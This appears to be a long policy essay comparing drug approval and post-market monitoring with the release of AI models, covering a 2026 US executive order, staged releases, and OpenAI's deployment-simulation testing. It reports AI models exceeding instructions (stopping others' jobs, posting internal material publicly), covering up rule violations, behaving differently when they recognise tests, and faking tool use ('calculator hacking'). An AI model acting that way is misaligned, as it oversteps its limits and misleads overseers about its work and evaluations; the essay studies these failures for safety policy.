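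Enforcement is the other main difficulty. A company can hardly sell a new medicine in secret, because doctors must prescribe it and insurers must agree to pay. An AI company could train a model without announcing it, or move to a country with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell see some hope in the cost of training, which limits the number of companies, and in the need for data centres large enough for others to notice. But regulators would also need people to check what the companies report. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 but had no comparable workforce for AI.

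The two authors recommend starting with lighter rules, such as registration, incident reports and standard tests, and using the results to find out whether approval could work. They do not list which FDA powers to keep. American drug law developed in a similar way. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the government inspect drugs and remove them once they were on sale, but gave it no veto over therapeutic drugs. Europe's drug regulators moved towards the stricter American standard, and countries with weaker rules did not weaken standards elsewhere.

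Congress took each of the big steps in that history, in 1938 and 1962, after a drug had killed or maimed people. If the worst harm from AI comes early, it may be irreversible. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge this problem and accept that catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

### The American turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington, where the White House had until then opposed most safety rules. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.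 That same week, Kevin Hassett said companies would have to prove models safe "just like an FDA drug."

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, is much weaker than Hassett's remark suggested. The text, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main provisions on new models:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
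- Developers may, if they wish, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, who are to use their early access partly to protect critical infrastructure. Several news reports described them instead as a period before public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer the government a week and still comply. The order gives the government no power to reject a model. It provides early access without the compulsory testing or the veto that Carpenter and Ezell treat as essential to approval.

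The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways dangerous models could get past review: a major developer might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The definition depends only on cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

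The order also called for a detailed framework within 60 days. In August, the White House said it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework. An official quoted in The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) said the framework was unclassified, but that the White House would not necessarily share it with everyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

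Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for public release instead of early versions, so the review would come after most of a company's experiments on its own model.

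The framework also leaves out open-weight models, even though review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterward.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy of the White House's AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and argued that a technology this important needs rules that are neither secret nor voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The rules may be less voluntary in practice than they look. Forlini also reports that in June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security, and that it then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. A company that has seen a competitor's models taken off the market has good reason to volunteer. The Next Web called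 the result a de facto gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

An informal gate like this provides some of the government leverage that the AI Now Institute describes, but little of the public knowledge. Drug companies know what the FDA requires, and researchers can argue about whether the requirements are right. When the threshold is classified and the procedure is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a hard test or an easy one.

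In September, OpenAI, which had made the main case for iterative deployment, asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would allow the government to block such models. The bill would also place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

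*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more bills that members of Congress had put forward by early December. The SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to FDA review, because it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

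## The case for staged release

The bills before Congress would have a regulator judge each advanced model before release. Staged release splits that judgement into several smaller ones. The developer gives the product to a small or vetted group first, then widens access as evidence comes in. Supporters can accept a lighter initial review as long as the early group is small and closely watched, its access is easy to cut off, and results from each stage justify moving to the next.

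The harm that a faulty product does in one stage of release is roughly the number of people exposed, times the daily risk to each, times the number of days before someone stops it. A thorough review before release lowers the daily risk, while staging leaves that risk unchanged but lowers the number of people exposed and the number of days. Drug trials already rely on staging, and the FDA's review before a small first trial is much lighter than its review before sale.

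For a few drugs, regulators have kept similar limits in place after approval. These restricted-distribution programmes limit who can get the drug and require a safety check before each new supply, whereas accelerated approval only postpones part of the proof.

### Clozapine: no blood, no drug

Clozapine, an antipsychotic, went on sale in Europe in the early 1970s. In 1975 the Finnish authorities reported eight cases of agranulocytosis among about 2,000 patients. Agranulocytosis is a near-total loss of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection, and it can be fatal. *Distinctive pattern of neutrophil count change in clozapine-associated, life-threatening agranulocytosis* (Taylor, Vallianatou and colleagues, 2022) gives the Finnish rate as about 0.4%, compared with estimates of 0.027% elsewhere. A fuller count later found ten Finnish cases, seven of them fatal. Clozapine came off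 the market in almost all countries.

Clozapine came back because it helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. Britain licensed it again in early 1989, according to *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias*, and the FDA approved it the same year. In the United States, the manufacturer kept a national registry of patients and enforced a rule of "no blood, no drug" (Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues, 1998, *Reducing Clozapine-Related Morbidity and Mortality*). Patients had a blood test every week and received the drug only if the result showed no serious fall in white cells.

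British rules require patients on clozapine to have weekly blood tests for 18 weeks, fortnightly tests for the rest of the first year, and a test every four weeks after that. A green result means treatment continues, amber means more frequent tests, and red means treatment stops. For most patients, a neutrophil count below 1.5 billion per litre is red. Two red results in a row put a patient on a list that all three British suppliers share, and the patient cannot normally have clozapine again.

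The tests have to be frequent because the harm develops fast. Taylor and colleagues examined nine life-threatening episodes at a London mental health trust. Neutrophils fell from above 2 billion per litre to below 0.5 billion in 8.4 days on average, and in five of the nine the fall took no longer than the week between two tests. Testing every four weeks would probably miss a fall this fast. All nine episodes came within the first 18 weeks of treatment, when testing is weekly.

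*Clozapine-induced agranulocytosis* reports that agranulocytosis occurred in 0.38% of more than 99,000 patients in the American registry's first five years, compared with 0.8% in an earlier American study. An American review credited the registry with the difference. That may be right, but neither figure comes from a trial that compared tested patients with untested ones.

The programme also did some harm. Neutrophil counts sometimes dip harmlessly, with or without clozapine, and frequent testing detects these dips. Of the roughly 3,500 people who started clozapine at the London trust over 14 years, 23 had a recorded episode of agranulocytosis, but Taylor and colleagues judged only nine episodes to be life-threatening. They argue that false alarms have deprived many patients of a drug they needed.

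Regulators were slow to correct this. In January 2025, *The time has come for revising the rules of clozapine blood monitoring*, a statement by European specialists, complained that most countries had left their rules unchanged for more than 35 years. That June, the FDA (2025) ended the American monitoring programme after reviewing 20 years of data and hearing from patients that the programme could block access to the drug. The agency still recommends the blood tests, but pharmacists no longer need to see the results. In July, European regulators recommended cutting tests to one a year after two years of uneventful treatment, according to a hospital newsletter from St Patrick's (2025).

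### Thalidomide's return

On 16 July 1998 the FDA (1998) announced that it had approved thalidomide, which Frances Kelsey had kept off the American market, as a treatment for the skin lesions of a complication of leprosy. In controlled trials, 70 to 80% of patients improved, against about 25% on a placebo. The manufacturer, Celgene, had to sell it through a programme called STEPS:

- Only registered doctors could prescribe it, and every patient had to register and answer regular surveys.
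- A woman who could become pregnant needed a negative test within the 24 hours before starting, then weekly tests for a month, and after that monthly or fortnightly ones. She also had to use two forms of contraception.
- Men had to use condoms, because nobody knew whether semen could carry the drug.
- Each prescription covered one month at most.

The last rule did much to enforce the others, because a patient on thalidomide who skipped the check-ups ran out of the drug within a month. A patient on an ordinary drug can often skip check-ups and keep taking it.

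Celgene also limited supply to 500 doctors and 500 pharmacies for the first three months, according to Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid Initial Availability Will Be Limited to 500 Physicians*. By the end of 2006 the programme had registered more than 20,000 prescribers and 136,000 patients, according to *RevAssist & S.T.E.P.S. Risk Management Strategies*, a presentation by Freeman, Celgene's head of drug safety. Freeman reported no birth defects from thalidomide in over a million prescription cycles.

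That is an impressive result for thalidomide, though it is the company's own count and partly reflects who was taking the drug. BioWorld reported that doctors had long prescribed it off-label for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Most people with myeloma are too old to become pregnant.

Freeman adds that because the programme kept contacting doctors, pharmacists and patients, Celgene received more reports of side effects than usual and knew who was taking the drug and at what dose. The programme required about 1,300 phone calls and 1,400 faxes a day.

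### The limited release of Mythos Preview

A hosted AI model suits this kind of programme even better than a drug does. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the fullest example so far.

The first stage was inside the company. Anthropic had normally let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training looked acceptable. This time it withheld an early version from most of them for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks. The team found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and wide internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job and it stopped everyone's. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public site.

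Anthropic said the 24 hours of testing missed this because the worst behaviour was rare and tended to come up in long working sessions, which are hard to simulate. The small test group had also covered fewer kinds of work. The company changed the training several times in response, and believes the final version is much better.

On 7 April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 outside partners at first, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to release models of the same class widely once it had new safeguards. Automated filters checked the partners' use for signs of attack work but did not block anything, so that defenders could use the model fully. Anthropic noted that its policy on catastrophic risk did not require it to limit the release, so it could lift the limits whenever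 it chose.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of outsiders in a private chat group got into the model on the day of the announcement and still had access two weeks later. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had not used the model for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

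One user of a model that finds software flaws could harm millions of people, so releasing it first to a small group does little to reduce the risk unless the developer can also trust everyone in that group.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. The announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), said that general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

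A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but filters risky requests. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the filters were deliberately cautious and would also catch some legitimate work (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). This may explain the short gap, since a filter that blocks too much is easier to build than a precise one. But Anthropic had said only that wider access depended on sufficient safeguards, and Anthropic itself decided what was sufficient, so outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met its original standard or the standard had changed.

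The unfiltered line still goes only to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the current version, lists a condition that resembles the clozapine rule. By default, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can check for misuse. But some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing can keep that agreement until a new monitoring system is ready. Under the clozapine programme, a pharmacist could not have waived the blood test for an established customer.

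### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI described a smaller case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July. It concerned an unreleased model, built to work on its own for very long periods, that had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI took these decisions:

1. It let a limited number of staff use the model, under monitoring.
2. When the model took actions that its users had not allowed, and that the existing evaluations had not predicted, OpenAI paused access.
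3. It turned the incidents into new evaluations and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can halt it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.
4. It replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards on. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.
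5. It restored limited internal access and kept watching. Several weeks later it had seen no serious breach.

This is the best evidence so far for staged release in AI. The first stage revealed a problem that testing had missed, and OpenAI paused access and restored it only after a further test. That test was fairly easy, however, because it replayed failures that OpenAI already knew about and had designed the safeguards to catch. OpenAI also evaluated the results itself.

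Stopping the model did not undo everything either. In one incident, the model posted its results on a public site after its user told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but other people had already seen the method, and several later entries in a public contest built on it. The leak was harmless because the method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but a leaked security flaw would have been just as hard to take back.

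### What a quiet first stage proves

A stage without incidents is good evidence only about people like its participants. Anthropic's partners were security teams defending their own software, and hardly any of them had reason to attack the filters or use the model for crime. Their good behaviour showed that defenders could use the model productively, but it was little evidence of what the public would do with Fable 5, so Anthropic had to rely on paid attackers and its own tests for that. OpenAI's staff are just as unlike the general public. The thalidomide programme coped better when its patients changed because the danger, pregnancy during treatment, was the same for everyone.

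Rare harms are a separate problem. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos versions covering up a rule violation in fewer than one in a million coding sessions. The table shows what to expect from 30 days at each stage, assuming that a harm occurs once in a million sessions, each partner runs 100 sessions a day, and the public runs 10 million a day.

| Stage | Sessions in 30 days | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none |
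|---|---|---|---|
| 50 partners | 150,000 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 200 partners | 600,000 | 0.6 | 55% |
| Public | 300 million | 300 | Practically zero |

The developer would most likely see no cases in either of the first two stages, then ten a day after public release. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case before public release, it would need about 3 million sessions, which would take 50 partners 600 days or 200 partners 150 days. Mythos Preview's partners had nine weeks before Fable 5 came out. These figures also hold only if someone notices every case.

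A small stage catches common faults well but often misses rare ones. While it lasts, it limits the damage a rare fault can do, but finding no faults is a weak reason to widen the release. For catching rare faults, the amount of use matters more than the number of users. Anthropic found its rare failures because staff across the company used the model heavily every day.

### Pressure to widen

Companies have a financial reason to widen a release quickly, because they earn little from a product that most customers can't buy. Fable 5 went on sale at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Competition is a better reason to hurry. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Once that happens, holding a model back protects fewer people, and defenders need the best tools they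 can get. This argument is reasonable, but a company that follows it will time each wider release by what its rivals do, regardless of what it learned from the previous stage.

Drug companies are also tempted to loosen the rules they release under. In the presentation on thalidomide, Freeman wanted companies to be able to make minor changes to programmes like thalidomide's without prior approval. Celgene still needed the FDA's agreement to loosen the main rules, and it could not sell the drug outside the programme. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own stages, decided for themselves whether they had passed them, and could change the rules partway through.

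To bind itself in a similar way, a developer would have to settle several things before the first stage begins:

- **How much use each stage needs.** The developer should count it in sessions, and work it out from the rarest harm that the stage is supposed to catch.
- **Who joins next.** If the next group will include people with bad motives, the developer has to test against such people first, because the current group cannot stand in for them.
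- **What users must let the developer see.** Anyone who refuses monitoring goes without access, including valuable customers.
- **What stops the stage.** This should be a specific result, like a red blood count, with a named person who has to act on it and a time limit for doing so.
- **When access expires.** If access ends on a fixed date unless the evidence supports renewing it, a developer that neglects the checks loses users instead of gaining them.
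- **What would justify looser rules.** Clozapine patients put up with decades of tests partly because nobody had settled this at the start.

The developer would also have to publish these terms and give an outside party the power to enforce them. Otherwise, it could rewrite them just before a launch. Even then, the terms could bind the developer only while it hosts the model, because publishing the weights would end every control on the list.

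## What tests before release can and cannot find

How long a stage of release must last depends on the rarest harm that the developer wants to catch, and the same arithmetic limits every test before release. Suppose a drug harms a fraction *p* of the people who take it. Each patient escapes the harm with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the rate at which such a clean trial would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

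(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials show no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/*n*, which never reaches zero however large *n* gets. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug programme suffers a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, a thousand of them could suffer a harm that no trial patient did. Many programmes are smaller. Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to work by Joseph Ross of Yale and colleagues reported in The Hospitalist. A six-month trial of 1,000 patients gives a bound of about 1 in 333 for harms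 that appear within those six months, and it cannot detect a harm that takes two years to develop.

The rule also assumes that investigators would recognise that the drug caused a single case. They might if the harm were as unusual as missing limbs, but not if it were a heart attack. If a drug raises the yearly rate of a harm from 1 to 1.5 cases per 1,000 patients, investigators who treat 3,000 patients for a year should expect 4.5 cases instead of 3, a difference that often arises by chance. Rare harms, like the bowel obstruction that ended sales of the vaccine RotaShield in 1999, therefore tend to become clear only after approval.

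An AI developer can run millions of trials where a drug company runs thousands, but people also use a popular model far more often than they take any drug. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a failure that happens once in ten million messages would happen 250 times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release, the developer would need 30 million realistic test messages, which users send in about 17 minutes. With one million test messages, the chance would be about 10%. Today's volume is probably higher, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports more than one billion active users of its models.

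The rule of three applies to tests that sample ordinary use, whereas red-teamers try to provoke failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary messages may occur once in ten attempts to provoke it, so a tester who suspects it can find it in an afternoon. Drug companies have much less freedom to test this way, because their test subjects are people. However, a red-teamer's success rate gives little idea of how often the failure will occur in real use, and no information about failures that nobody thought to provoke.

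### What drug review misses

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American label) and FDA safety communications. These 123 events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. For half of those 71, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

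Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. This suggests that the FDA was mostly right about which drugs to allow but knew much less about their dangers. The count includes only harms that somebody noticed, so the true share of drugs approved with undiscovered problems was probably higher.

A later study, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026), suggests that safety actions after approval may have become less common. It found them for 23% of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. In 2007 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale. Before the change took effect, 21% of new drugs had a safety action within five years of approval, compared with 14% afterwards, though the drop was small enough to be chance. Among drugs that had an action in their first five years, the median time from approval to that action fell from 3.1 years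 to 1.8.

Downing and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval, a lighter form of review, had 2.2 times as many safety events as other drugs, after adjusting for other differences. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%). That count includes 33 drugs with new warnings and precautions on their labels, a category that Downing and colleagues left out. By their narrower measure, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would count.

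Rushing can also make review less reliable. The 1992 law that sped up drug approval gave the FDA deadlines, later set at six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with two colleagues that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. After the FDA found mistakes in the data, Carpenter corrected them and added newer evidence. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that 15% of the 88 drugs approved on deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful of cases could change the result.

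In a second study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the same pattern with more measures of harm. They suggested that a looming deadline leaves reviewers less time for the last part of the work, when they settle the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaned data, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and harm.

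A separate study by Downing and colleagues found 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near a deadline, so the pattern is probably real. Its cause is less certain. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they reach the deadline more often, and they might have caused trouble however long the FDA had taken. In the same study, drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events, as one would expect if easy cases go through quickly. Haste also can't explain Doernberg and colleagues' finding that more recent drugs with reviews of over 400 days faced safety actions sooner than others.

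The 30-day maximum in President Trump's June order on AI is also a deadline, and it would be most restrictive for the models that take longest to understand.

### Models that recognise a test

A molecule acts on the body in the same way inside a trial and outside it, but an AI model may behave differently in a test because it can recognise the test from its wording. The rule of three would then be unreliable, since it assumes that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real conversation in a thousand, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised and passed ten million tests, the developer would put the failure rate below 1 in 3.3 million, and the true rate would be over 3,000 times higher. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident without correcting the error.

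In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

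A model that can identify a test when asked may still not consider whether it is being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In two groups of tests designed to reveal scheming or cheating, the model reasoned explicitly that it was under evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how an overseer would judge its answer in 62% to 76% of these test samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Automated monitors flagged such reasoning as affecting the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replays of real conversations. Developers therefore have good reason to distrust a clean score, but these results don't show how much to correct it.

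### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's remedy is to build the test out of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, describes a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, from users who allow such use of their data, and removes identifying details.
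2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the candidate model write the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each known kind, another model grades the replies under fixed instructions. The share that it flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

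The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and checked these forecasts against conversations from after its release, which made up more than half of the total. They also made similar forecasts in hindsight for earlier models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or about 7. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

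| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

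In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their test setup and the system that serves real users, and they have since addressed those differences.

OpenAI compared the simulation with its existing "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

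The simulation scored about as well on average as the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, because many of the rates hardly changed. It came closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially. Those 11 matter most, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories they will be. The simulation also predicted a large fall in false statements of fact, but the rate rose.

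The forecasts were also pre-registered less strictly than readers might assume. The team filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the method after the release and filed a second set on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set was still blind, but only the March set could have informed a decision to release, and it showed no statistically significant advantage over either rival.

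OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that rare would happen 12,500 times a day. The limit is higher still for behaviours that nobody had listed in advance. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment, and assumed that the audit would detect a new kind only after it had appeared ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out those more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 233,000 for the same sample, but only if a single case were enough to recognise the problem.

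The replays largely avoid the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. In that comparison, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. A newer model would be continuing conversations begun by an older one, and might notice the difference.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The company tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. When a third model had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated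 one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. A developer can run this kind of test before its own staff start using a model, a stage that most proposals for review before sale leave out.

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older models. With 100,000 of these conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The simulation correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to spot a large difference between models, and an auditor could apply the method to any company's model. But the team checked it only on OpenAI's models,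 and the WildChat conversations came from ChatGPT users.

### What monitoring gives the next review

OpenAI can run Deployment Simulation, a test before release, only because it monitored earlier releases. It takes the questions for each new model from the previous model's logs, and recent logs provide better questions than old public logs. Monitoring after release then shows how good the test was. Without that check, OpenAI would still believe that GPT-5.4 commits calculator hacking in fewer than 2 replies per 100,000, and would not have looked for the fault in its setup.

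This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that deployment aids safety, but monitoring helps here by strengthening pre-release review, which gives no reason to relax that review. OpenAI itself presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests of extreme risks. A company that skipped the review would lose most of what it could learn from its logs before releasing its next model.

This mainly benefits companies that host their models and keep records of conversations. A developer that publishes weights sees few of its users' conversations, and a new company has no past users. Both would have to rely on a public dataset like WildChat.

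### Harms that more testing would not catch

Testing on a larger sample helps find rare harms, but not a common harm that nobody is checking for. The flattery in the 2025 GPT-4o update was not rare, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for it. Thalidomide's makers could have enrolled many more adults in trials without learning anything about birth defects.

The remedy is to examine results without a fixed list, as the audit step in Deployment Simulation does. According to Williams and colleagues, that audit would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. One success in hindsight with a fairly common fault is weak evidence that the audit would catch a subtler one. The audit also depends on models writing out their reasoning honestly. If a future model's written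 reasoning hid its intentions, the audit could miss deception even in a conversation it had sampled.

Tests also miss harms caused by uses that do not exist yet. The asthma inhaler that killed children in the 1960s did so when patients overused it, which they had no occasion to do in a supervised trial. People's use of AI models changes quickly. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day than they did at first and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of the weekly variation came from OpenAI's adjustments, but some probably reflects changes in what people were asking.

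So far these shifts have had little effect on the accuracy of the forecasts. If the test setup had matched the real system perfectly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the GPT-5 models were close relatives, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. People seldom ask a model for something they know it can't do, so the old logs contain few of the requests that a much more capable model would receive. The method is therefore least reliable for the models whose release is most worrying, and developers still depend on red-teamers to imagine new uses of those models before the public finds them.

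## What monitoring after release can and cannot see

A harm that tests before release miss will continue until someone connects it with the product. In medicine, the first hint is usually a spontaneous report, but a single report proves very little. Regulators therefore look for a safety signal, in large part by counting reports. A safety signal is evidence that a product may be causing a harm, strong enough to warrant investigation.

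### From reports to a signal

A database of spontaneous reports doesn't show how many people took each drug, so nobody can use it alone to work out how often a drug causes a reaction. Disproportionality analysis gets around this by comparing one drug's reports with those for other drugs. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested a simple measure of this kind, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), on Britain's national database of reports.

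| Number of reports | Liver failure | All other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | A = 12 | B = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | C = 1,000 | D = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [A/(A + B)] ÷ [C/(C + D)] = (12/400) ÷ (1,000/100,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

Liver failure makes up three times as large a share of the new drug's reports as of other drugs' reports, which is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 3. Evans and colleagues counted a result as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and chance alone would give a value of 4 or more about once in 20 tries. Here it is about 16, so the drug is investigated.

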